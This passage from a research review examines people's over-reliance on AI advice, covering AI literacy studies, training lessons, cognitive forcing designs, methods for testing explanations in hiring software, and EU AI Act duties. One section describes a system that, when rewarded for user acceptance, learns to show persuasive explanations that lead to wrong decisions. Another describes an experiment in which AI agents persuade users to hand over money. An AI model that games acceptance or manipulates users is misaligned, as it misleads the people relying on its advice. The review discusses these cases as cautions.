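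However, the developer has to find the failures first. If nobody has checked how the system handles foreign qualifications, a recruiter won't learn about those failures from a description based on test results for warehouse workers and designers.

An uncertainty display is easier to provide, because software can often calculate uncertainty for each case. In a preregistered study, *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) compared people who saw only an AI's recommendations with people who also saw how uncertain the AI was. The uncertainty display alone improved neither team performance nor people's mental models of the AI.

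A user can know that an AI is unsure without knowing whether she is likely to do better. Schäfer and colleagues therefore gave another group both the uncertainty display and guidance on what people and the AI can each do. The guidance significantly improved correct self-reliance (keeping a correct first answer despite wrong advice) and, to some extent, overall team performance.

The result for uncertainty alone conflicts with *Why not both?*, where uncertainty estimates were enough to improve performance. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In exploratory analyses, Schäfer and colleagues found signs that performance depended on the uncertainty of the task and the difficulty and type of case, rather than on people's skill with numbers, need for cognition or familiarity with the display.

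Schäfer and colleagues tested whether any improvement in performance came from a better mental model. The uncertainty display alone did not improve performance. For the guidance, their abstract reports better self-reliance but no mediated effect, so it gives no reason to credit the gain to a more accurate mental model. The guidance may instead have made people more confident in their own first answers. They would then have kept more of their wrong answers as well as their right ones, but the partial improvement in overall performance suggests that they lost less by keeping wrong answers than they gained by keeping right ones.

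## What knowing or learning about AI changes

Researchers can study the effect of long-standing knowledge of AI only by comparing people who already differ in it. Those people may also differ in age, education, confidence or interest in technology, any of which could affect whether they follow a recommendation. The effect of a course on AI is easier to study because researchers can assign people to it at random. If those who took the course then behave differently from those who didn't, the course is the likely cause.

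### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

Many studies measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. In an experiment with 410 HR managers, Kalff and Simbeck used 15 statements from the 30-item SNAIL questionnaire, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. The managers rated how well they could, for example, explain how machine learning works at a general level or name weaknesses of AI, but nobody tested whether they could.

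In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used multiple-choice tests instead. They wrote 47 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation, then kept 25 after feedback from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Among 234 undergraduates, the median score was 18. For a shorter test, they gave Claude and ChatGPT the 17 competencies that Long and Magerko had identified, asked both to write a question on each, and chose the better question for each competency.

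A self-rating mixes what people know with how confident they are. Suppose a self-rating is the sum of knowledge K and confidence C, the two are unrelated, and each extra point of K or C changes how much a person follows the AI by k or c. A researcher who compares following with self-ratings will then find a slope of

slope = (k × variance of K + c × variance of C) / (variance of K + variance of C)

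If knowledge makes people follow the AI less (k = −0.3), confidence makes them follow it more (c = 0.5), and both vary equally, the slope is +0.1. People who rate themselves as more literate will then follow the AI slightly more, even though knowledge has the opposite effect. If confident people instead prefer their own judgment, c is also negative. The slope will then overstate how much knowledge reduces following if c is more negative than k, and understate it if c is less negative.

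Some self-ratings predict skill better than others. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked people to rate their familiarity with seven AI-related items. They adapted the items from a questionnaire on web terms. Ratings on that questionnaire had predicted people's observed web skills better than a single overall self-rating did.

Knowledge tests avoid the problem of confidence, but careless answers can distort their results. Someone who clicks at random will get a low score and may also report using AI tools she has never opened. A test can also ask about the wrong things. For example, a recruiter may know which laws apply to AI but not know how to tell whether a suitability score is wrong.

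### Lower literacy and greater interest in AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. When Tully and colleagues surveyed 301 people online, 64 per cent made this prediction and 17 per cent predicted the opposite. All 36 senior executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

Tully and colleagues found the reverse in most of their seven studies. In one, they showed undergraduates an essay by ChatGPT and asked how they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right on an AI literacy test gave answers about half a point lower on this scale. Test scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in students' answers, judging by the published statistics.

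The same pattern appeared among 401 online workers who reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology. Careless answers could produce this pattern, because random clicking leads to low test scores and high reported use. In the student study, 42 per cent of participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading properly, but the result remained significant when they were excluded.

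*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalysed the data on the five tools, which included image generators, health apps and writing assistants. It accepts that people with lower AI literacy reported more use overall, but argues that averaging such different tools hides different kinds of behaviour. It also argues that the data don't support a general link between low literacy and interest in AI.

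Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. They measured literacy with an index of AI-related jobs, courses and programming activity, and interest in AI with a survey of public attitudes. When one country's index score was twice another's, the share of people giving favourable answers about AI tended to be about 6 percentage points lower. The gap shrank to under 4 points after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy. A country with many AI engineers may have a public that knows little about AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence about individuals than the surveys are.

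The researchers' explanation is that people who don't understand how AI works find it magical. For instance, someone may think that an AI needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny, and feel awe when it succeeds. A person who knows that the software matches patterns in earlier jokes will be less impressed. In one of the studies, with 1,000 participants, people who scored higher on the test thought AI was more capable and feared it less, but were slightly less interested in using it.

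If that explanation is right, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The last study tested this by asking 1,006 people whether they would prefer an AI or a person to do each of several tasks. For tasks associated with human qualities, preferences shifted 0.12 points towards a person with each extra correct answer on the test. For tasks that people associate as much with machines, they shifted 0.08 points towards the AI.

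Someone with high AI literacy might therefore welcome software that calculates credit risk but object to software that judges an applicant's personality. But these studies measured whether people wanted to use AI, not whether they followed its advice. A recruiter who dislikes hiring software may still follow most of its scores once her employer installs it, and one who finds it magical may overrule it when it rejects the applicant she prefers.

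### Literate users who followed the AI more

Yazan and colleagues measured whether 407 people in the UK changed a decision after talking to an AI. They told participants about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued it was too high, and then decided again. The assistant never recommended a decision, but the researchers counted a switch to rejection as following its advice.

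Between 54 and 60 per cent of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style. People who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to reject it (standardised estimate 0.176, p = 0.008). Roughly, someone with a 57 per cent chance of switching would have about a 66 per cent chance if she rated her AI literacy one standard deviation higher.

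These more literate participants trusted the assistant's competence slightly less (−0.137), and participants who trusted its competence less also followed it less (0.209). Including this path lowers the effect of literacy on following only slightly, from 0.176 to a total of about 0.15 (0.176 − 0.137 × 0.209). In the age-guessing experiment by Kühl and colleagues, by contrast, self-rated literacy had a negative direct effect on following the AI's answers. One possible reason is that everyone has some experience of guessing ages, while nobody had any knowledge of a fictional flood barrier.

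Yazan and colleagues suggest that literate participants may have overrated their own ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or may have followed its advice strategically without thinking it very competent. They tested neither explanation. They also suggest that their literacy measure may partly reflect confidence, which would help explain why its results run opposite to those from the tests Tully and colleagues used. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so the contrast doesn't show that either measure is wrong.

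The experiment was designed so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer about the budget. It can therefore show that people with higher AI literacy followed the AI more, but not that they over-relied on it. If the assistant had been right and the experts wrong, the same switches would have been good decisions.

Overconfidence could still lead to over-reliance at work. Yazan and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that people with higher AI literacy can misjudge how well they perform with AI. A recruiter who believes that nearly all her decisions with the software are right will see little point in checking its scores, even if she knows a lot about AI.

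### HR managers who felt better informed

Kalff and Simbeck's experiment shows that a self-rating, a feeling of being well informed and actual understanding can differ. The HR managers first saw a dashboard that ranked three job applicants without an explanation. They then saw a version with one of three randomly assigned types of explanation: the features that mattered for each applicant, such as work experience or expected salary; a counterfactual, such as the salary at which an applicant would drop in the ranking; or the general criteria behind the ranking.

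After each dashboard, managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, understandable, useful and practical it was. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five statements about it, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation appeared, grouped by managers' self-rated AI literacy.

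| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Each statement had three possible answers, so guessing every time would average 1.67 out of 5. Most groups scored only somewhat higher. General criteria lowered scores at every level of literacy, and counterfactuals lowered them among managers with low literacy.

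Only managers with high literacy who saw the important features improved significantly. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that this group was unusual, because it did much worse on the plain dashboard than other highly literate managers. Its low starting score can explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it. The two other high-literacy groups started at an average of about 2.4, and a rise from there to 3.35 would still be almost a full point. But the group probably had only about 45 members, so the result needs repeating.

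Managers' opinions of the dashboard improved more consistently. All three explanations significantly raised ratings among managers with medium or high literacy. Ratings also rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points among managers with low literacy. These increases were not significant, but there were only about 30 such managers for each explanation. The researchers did not report testing whether the gains differed between literacy levels, so it is unclear whether less literate managers benefited less. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so practice may also have affected the ratings and scores.

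On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their AI literacy as low got about 2.8 answers right on average, compared with about 2.2 for those who rated it as high. The researchers take this as a sign of overconfidence. Managers with more experience of AI may instead have filled gaps in the dashboard with what they knew about similar software, when the right answer was that the dashboard didn't include that information. At work, either habit could lead a manager to rely on reasons the software had not used. But managers did not choose an applicant in the experiment, so it can't show whether the explanations or their literacy affected which recommendations they would follow.

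### Lessons on how AI works

Teaching people about AI can separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of other traits that knowledgeable people may share. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), the team behind the mushroom photographs, tried this in an earlier experiment with 410 people, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*. Participants went on a virtual mushroom hunt, where they had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones. An app showed them how an AI classified each mushroom. Some participants also saw explanations, which combined feature attributions with similar examples, and some received extra information about how the AI worked.

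The researchers crossed the two, so that there were four groups:

| | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | A | B |
| Explanations | C | D |

If the letters stand for each group's average performance, then

effect of the lesson = (B + D)/2 − (A + C)/2

effect of explanations = (C + D)/2 − (A + B)/2

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

The interaction is how much more the lesson helps people who see explanations than people who don't. Kühl and colleagues had suggested that people with low AI literacy don't know what to do with explanations. If so, a lesson should make explanations more useful, and the interaction should be positive.

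Leichtmann and colleagues expected a lesson about AI to help participants, but it had no detectable effect on performance. Neither did participants' existing knowledge of AI or of mushrooms. People who saw explanations performed better and had more appropriate levels of trust.

With about 205 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. An interaction would have had to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably, because it is the difference between two differences, each estimated from only half of the participants. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large general benefit than against a modest improvement in how people use explanations.

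Such a lesson might also fail because knowing that an AI learned from thousands of photographs doesn't show the picker whether it is wrong about the mushroom on the screen. A similar photo gives them something to compare that mushroom with.

Lessons on how AI works may help more when the danger is that AI will persuade people. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model during its training. They choose likely next words, imitate example answers, and then learn to pick the responses that people prefer. After each choice, the game gives a short lesson and shows whether the player's performance as a model has improved.

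The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI agent in one of three situations. The agent either asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew they would not lose real money, but the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

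The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower among people who had played the game than among those who had watched the video. The relative fall in the share of people persuaded is smaller than that. If half of those who watched the video had been persuaded, the figure for players would have been about 37 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval for the odds ratio of 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect.

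Fan and colleagues see signs that players became more discerning as well as more resistant. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 from people who had watched the video, and gave the agent with no cause $43, compared with $61. But those averages leave out people who refused, and the game may have changed who refused. Players were less likely to be persuaded in all three situations, including by the charity, which fits a general resistance to AI requests better than an ability to tell good requests from bad ones.

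The game also taught more than how language models work. It included examples of manipulation, had players write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how AI can appeal to emotions or adapt its message to the listener. A warning about these tactics might have worked equally well without the parts on training. The game was also more interactive than the history video, so players may have been more alert than viewers when they met the agent.

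The game raised self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70, but this rise does not explain the change in behaviour. In a mediation analysis, people with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade (estimate −0.04, p = 0.72). Players also rated themselves higher on choosing tools to program an AI, although the game only involved picking words and answers, so part of the rise may have been confidence. Anyone who judges a course by how literate people feel afterwards could mistake that confidence for better decisions.

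### Lessons on one's own limits

Some people reject good advice because they overestimate their own ability. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate themselves because they also lack the skill to see how badly they are doing. The experiment by He and colleagues used a tutorial meant to help people judge their own ability at logical reasoning. Kruger and Dunning had earlier found that training people in a skill also made their estimates of their own ability more accurate.

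*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can lead to over-reliance, and misjudging one's own can lead to under-reliance. A lesson about one's own limits should therefore affect people differently. For example, a recruiter might judge 60 per cent of applicants correctly but think she gets 85 per cent right, while her software is right 75 per cent of the time. If she learns her true accuracy, she has a good reason to follow the software more. A colleague who is right 80 per cent of the time but thinks she gets 70 per cent right needs to learn that she underestimates herself. If both simply hear that people overestimate themselves, the colleague may begin to accept recommendations that she was right to reject.

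According to Fan and colleagues, earlier teaching about machine learning often used static materials. They cite as an example a 2022 study by Chiang and Yin on how machine-learning lessons affect laypeople's reliance on machine-learning models.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial aimed to test whether physicians with AI training, who could choose whether to use the model, are less accurate when it gives wrong recommendations than when its recommendations are error-free.

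Such a trial can show whether trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show how much their training protected them, because it doesn't include physicians without training. The benefit of training would be

benefit = fall in accuracy among untrained physicians − fall in accuracy among trained physicians

If wrong AI advice lowered trained physicians' accuracy by 15 percentage points, that drop alone wouldn't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 15 points, which would mean the training achieved nothing, or they might have lost 30, which would mean it halved the loss. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the training as well as the wrong advice.

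### A workshop on checking

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils aged 13 to 15 a procedure to use with any language model. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, the pupils learned how these models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practised the procedure in small groups. For each exercise, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and changed the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

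Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to work on six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. The researchers did not tell the pupils that half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 79% | 74% |
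| Accepted incomplete prompts | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a further question after using an incomplete prompt | 28% | 59% |

Pupils who had attended were more likely to reject incomplete prompts, and when they did use one, they were much more likely to ask another question. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also followed the quality of the prompts more closely. Their final answers to the science problems were slightly better.

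The workshop reduced acceptance of incomplete prompts by 15 percentage points and of complete ones by only 5, but the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The workshop may have made pupils more selective, as a good lesson should, or somewhat more reluctant to accept any suggestion. The result for further questions is stronger statistically, but it compares only pupils who had accepted an incomplete prompt, and the workshop changed which pupils did so.

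The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the researchers could not assign pupils at random. Their analysis accounted for repeated answers by the same pupil but not for differences between classes, such as having a teacher who encourages questions. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less motivated than the others, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

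Before giving pupils science problems, Clerc and colleagues had them rate their own use of AI and their awareness of their own thinking. These ratings did not reliably predict how pupils behaved or how well they did. Similarly, self-rated literacy did not predict who was persuaded in LLMimic. This is another reason to measure what people do after a lesson.

### Which kinds of lesson changed behaviour

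Three of these lessons can be compared by what people did afterwards.

| Study | What the lesson taught | When people were tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leichtmann and colleagues | How the AI worked | In the same experiment | No detected effect on performance |
| Fan and colleagues | How language models learn and persuade | In the same session | Fewer people persuaded, whatever the request |
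| Clerc and colleagues | How language models fail and how to check them | Two days later | More questions and fewer incomplete prompts accepted |

The most specific behaviour changed after the lesson that let people practise it. General knowledge about AI has helped less with decisions that have a right answer. The lesson on how the mushroom AI worked made no detectable difference, and the students in Skitka's study followed most of an aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail. Information about where a particular AI fails has helped more, as in the experiment where people were told how well an AI performed on different groups of cases.

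A lesson that makes people follow AI less can lead to better or worse decisions, depending on what it teaches. For example, a recruiter might use software that recommends either rejecting or interviewing each of 100 applicants, and 80 of its recommendations are correct. If she follows them all, she makes 80 correct decisions. If a general lesson on the dangers of AI makes her override one recommendation in ten, without helping her choose which, she will on average override eight correct ones and two wrong ones, and make 74 correct decisions. If she instead learns a check that catches half of the wrong recommendations and makes her override only two correct ones, she will make 88 correct decisions.

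This comparison can't establish that teaching a procedure works better than teaching facts, because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and measures. A fair test would randomly assign people to five groups and give everyone the same task. Four groups would each get a different lesson, on general facts, a particular system's failures, their own limits or a checking procedure, and the fifth would get no lesson. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 390 people in each, or nearly 2,000 in total.

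Such a test should also include a second round of decisions weeks or months later. The longest delay among these lessons was two days, in the school study, and Clerc and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both call for longer studies. Lessons may also lose their value in different ways. A recruiter who remembers that her software undervalues foreign qualifications can still be misled after an update corrects that fault and introduces another. A checking procedure doesn't depend on the software staying the same, but it helps only if she keeps using it when she is busy and the last fifty scores have looked right.

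## Designing and regulating decision support against over-reliance

A recruiter who has learned to check her software's scores may stop checking them when she is busy. Designers can build the check into the software with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts users as they decide and makes them think about the case before accepting the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules such as naming an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

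These features differ in what they make the user do. The drawbacks in the table are possibilities, not findings.

| What the user has to do | Example in hiring software | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The recruiter enters her decision before the score appears | She defends her first answer against correct advice |
| Wait | The score appears 30 seconds after the CV | She spends the time on something else |
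| Request the advice | She presses a button to see the score | She misses good advice, or presses it every time from habit |
| Inspect evidence | She has to open the part of the CV that lowered the score | She opens it without reading it |
| Answer a question | She types a reason why the score might be wrong | She types the same reason each time |

All of these measures take time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 CVs adds up to 100 minutes, although the recruiter can spend some of that time reading.

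### What forced engagement has achieved

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that cognitive forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simpler designs that showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation. However, people tended to trust and prefer a system less when they performed better with it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that lets its recruiters choose the design they like best may therefore end up with the one where they miss the most mistakes.

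Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking, benefited more from forcing functions than others did. Suppose that recruiters accept 40 per cent of wrong recommendations, and a forcing function halves that rate for half of them but does not change it for the rest. The average falls to 30 per cent, which hides the fact that half of the recruiters still accept as many wrong recommendations as before.

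*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in conversations with AI, cites a later experiment in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The result fits the uneven benefit in the earlier experiment. The interventions may also have failed because thinking for longer exposes a mistake only if the person knows what to look for.

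Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. But they point out that experiments often ignore task difficulty, and that people without expertise rely on AI more as tasks become more complex. Cognitive forcing that works on easy tasks may therefore fail on complex ones, where users need it most.

### A test that separated correct and wrong advice

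A forcing function could reduce over-reliance by making people reject both correct and wrong advice more often, so a test needs to measure how people respond to each separately. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with the suggestion and one of six displays.

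The percentages below are calculated from the study's published counts of how answers changed after the AI's suggestion. Those counts combine all six groups.

| Change in the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 200 of 481 (42%) | 19 of 283 (7%) |
| From right to wrong | 62 of 1,193 (5%) | 94 of 203 (46%) |

In one experiment, participants corrected 42 per cent of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up 46 per cent of their correct answers when it was wrong. They had committed to an answer each time before seeing the advice, so deciding first did not make them selective about when to follow it. Deciding first may still have reduced over-reliance, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the advice from the start.

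The AI's suggestions raised the share of correct answers only from 64.6 to 67.5 per cent. The AI itself was right 77.5 per cent of the time, so the participants would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

In the third round, 18 people saw each display. One showed the AI's confidence beside the user's own, and people who saw it gave significantly more correct answers (p = 0.004). Two others gave people more to do, with questions about the AI's suggestion or a request for their own feedback. Neither significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.302 and 0.674). Chen and colleagues suggest that these displays demanded too much effort. That may be right, but a comparison of two groups of 18 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is almost a full standard deviation or larger. The results therefore can't show that confidence scores work better than questions.

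The results for explanations contradict each other. According to the abstract, text explanations improved accuracy. The results section reports that visual explanations did (p = 0.018), but also lists them among the displays that had no significant effect (p = 0.673). The researchers probably mixed up the two labels in one of these places. The abstract also calls the improvement from a chart of past performance significant, but the results section gives it a p-value of 0.092.

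Among people who saw text explanations, the average rating of the system's reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56, but the rating of its complexity also rose, from 5.11 to 5.78. Trust fell slightly, though not significantly, from 5.17 to 4.89. A company that measured only one of these could report that the explanations had succeeded, failed or made no difference, depending on which one it chose.

### Making the check easier

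Forcing people to check AI output is less useful when checking is hard, and some designs make it easier instead. According to *AI Watchdog*, users in one experiment were better at verifying and steering the AI's output when data-analysis tasks were divided into smaller goals and assumptions they could edit. In another experiment, people relied on incorrect answers least when they saw the AI's complete solution, more when they saw part of it, and most when they saw no explanation. The partial solution left people more work than the complete one but helped less, so making people work harder doesn't always help. The result fits the idea that people catch more errors when an explanation makes checking easier.

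Participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues could open the evidence but didn't have to. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if inspection were compulsory, and people might just click through the evidence out of habit.

Much less is known about tasks with no single right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly used multiple-choice decisions, where the AI's answer is either right or wrong. It explores measuring the AI's influence by how similar a person's text is to the AI's, and proposes a writing interface that encourages reflection. Like the agreement rate, similarity doesn't distinguish influence from independent agreement. A recruiter who would have written "strong warehouse experience" anyway looks as influenced as one who copied it from the AI.

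### Adapting explanations to the user or the case

A forcing function or an explanation that suits one recruiter may only slow another down. Romeo and Conti reviewed studies with 19,774 participants in total and found that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. They recommend explanations that adapt to the user and encourage independent checking.

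Adapting an explanation to a recruiter's ability requires data on where she makes mistakes. The data must include her decisions without the AI, the correct answers, and enough cases of each kind to separate ability from luck. If she has judged ten designers alone and got seven right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. Asking her to rate her own AI literacy is quicker, but such ratings partly measure confidence. Keeping records also creates a problem, because a recruiter who knows that her employer has a file of her errors may follow the software to protect herself.

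Experiments suggest that people differ in which explanations they can use, but few have tested adapting explanations to the user. For example, Kalff and Simbeck found that the effect of explanations varied with HR managers' self-rated literacy, but they assigned the explanations at random rather than by literacy. To show that adaptation helps, researchers would have to compare adapted explanations with the single explanation that works best overall.

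Adapting decision support to the case takes less personal data than adapting it to the user, but the software needs either a well-calibrated estimate of its chance of being right or a way to recognise unusual cases. The message about unusual apartments helped in the apartment-price experiments, whereas Bansal and colleagues' display of reasons for two answers did not clearly help. Exploratory results from Schäfer and colleagues also favour adapting to the case.

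Software could also interrupt users only on recommendations with low confidence scores. Suppose it is wrong about 40 of 200 job applicants, and 24 of those mistakes are among the 40 recommendations with the lowest scores. A 30-second wait on only those 40 adds 20 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for all 200, and covers 60 per cent of the mistakes. But the other 16 mistakes are among the higher-scoring recommendations, and a recruiter who learns that these never trigger a wait may check them even less than before.

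A system that learns which explanations to show can learn to show the wrong ones if its developer rewards it when users accept its recommendations. Suppose hiring software recommends either rejecting or interviewing each applicant and is right 80 per cent of the time, and the developer tries two styles of explanation.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 90% | 88% |
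| Wrong recommendations accepted | 70% | 30% |
| All recommendations accepted | 86% | 76% |
| Correct final decisions | 78% | 84% |

A system that maximises acceptance will choose explanation style A, even though it leads to more wrong decisions. Developers may be tempted to maximise acceptance because the software records it immediately, while the firm may not learn for a year whether an applicant was any good. Personalisation increases the risk. If one recruiter accepts any recommendation that comes with a chart and another accepts any that cites past hires, the system will learn to show each recruiter the explanation that persuades them. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the system for correct final decisions on cases with known answers, and by checking that recruiters don't accept wrong advice more often.

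### Testing an explanation in a working system

Most experiments on explanations used people who had never done the task, so a company can't assume that its own recruiters will respond the same way. It can test them by randomly assigning half to see the software's recommendation alone and half to see it with the explanation, keeping everything else on the screen the same. Randomizing by recruiter is better than randomizing by CV, because a recruiter who sees explanations for some applicants may apply what she learns from them to the others.

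The test needs cases in which the company knows whether the software is right. The company can mix in old applications from people whose later performance it has on record. These should include mistakes the software actually made, because artificial ones may be easier or harder to spot. Decisions about the old applications must not count, so that no real applicant loses a job because of the test. The old applications come only from people the company hired, so they don't represent everyone who applies.

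Asking recruiters for an answer before they see the software's recommendation would show whether it changed their minds, but asking can also change how much they follow it. The company can therefore ask for a first answer in a random half of the test cases and use the normal procedure in the other half. If explanations have different effects in the two halves, the company should give more weight to the results from the normal procedure.

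The results should state separately how often recruiters adopted correct advice and how often they adopted wrong advice. Suppose they accept 40 per cent of wrong recommendations without explanations, and the company wants to detect a fall to 30 per cent four times out of five. It needs about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group if the decisions are independent. They aren't, because some recruiters accept more than others. The usual correction is

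decisions needed = 350 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each recruiter sees and ρ is how similar one recruiter's decisions are to each other, from 0 to 1. With m at 20 and ρ at 0.1, the company needs about 1,015 decisions, or 51 recruiters, in each group. A small firm would have to pool its results with others that use the same software, and the developer is in the best position to organise this.

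The company should repeat the test after a few months, with new cases and the same groups. Recruiters may read explanations carefully in the first week and ignore them by the tenth. They may also learn from the explanations where the software fails, which would increase the benefit. A software update is another reason to test again.

To decide whether to keep the explanation, the company can combine the two rates:

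change in value = g × p × Δa − l × (1 − p) × Δb − t

Here p is how often the software is right when it disagrees with the recruiter. It is measured in normal work because the test deliberately contains extra mistakes. Δa is the change in how often recruiters adopt correct advice, and Δb is the change in how often they adopt wrong advice. The gain from adopting correct advice is g, the loss from adopting wrong advice is l, and the cost of the extra time is t.

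Suppose the AI is right in 70% of the cases where it and a recruiter disagree, and explanations raise adoption of correct advice by 10 percentage points and of wrong advice by 5. Recruiters then make 5.5 more correct decisions in every 100 disagreements (7 − 1.5), which is a net benefit if adopting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful and reading the explanations takes no time. If adopting wrong advice is five times as harmful, the explanations do slightly more harm than good (7 − 7.5). The company should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick the weights that favour the product.

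The case for keeping an explanation is clearest when it leads recruiters to adopt less wrong advice and at least as much correct advice. If they adopt more of both, the company should keep the explanation only if the confidence interval for the change in value lies above zero in both the first round and the repeat. Higher trust or satisfaction is not enough. An explanation with no measurable effect still takes time to read, so the company should remove it from the recruiter's screen unless it serves another purpose, such as helping auditors or answering an applicant's questions.

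### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes providers from deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and market them under their own name, while deployers use them at work. The firm that sells the hiring software is a provider, and the recruiter's employer is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and law enforcement.

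*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act on 27 July 2026. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force. Four articles of the amended Act are relevant to over-reliance and explanations.

| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
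| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems inform deployers about accuracy, limits and use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Open to argument |

The earlier date for Articles 13 and 14 covers systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, which can include hiring software. The later date covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore keep using the same hiring software for years after 2027 without these duties applying.

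### Training and information for the people who use AI

Article 4 covers AI systems in general, including those that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union explains in the regulation's introduction that strict obligations did not suit all companies and burdened smaller ones in particular. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), companies will in practice need to document training and awareness programmes but not certify each employee's competence.

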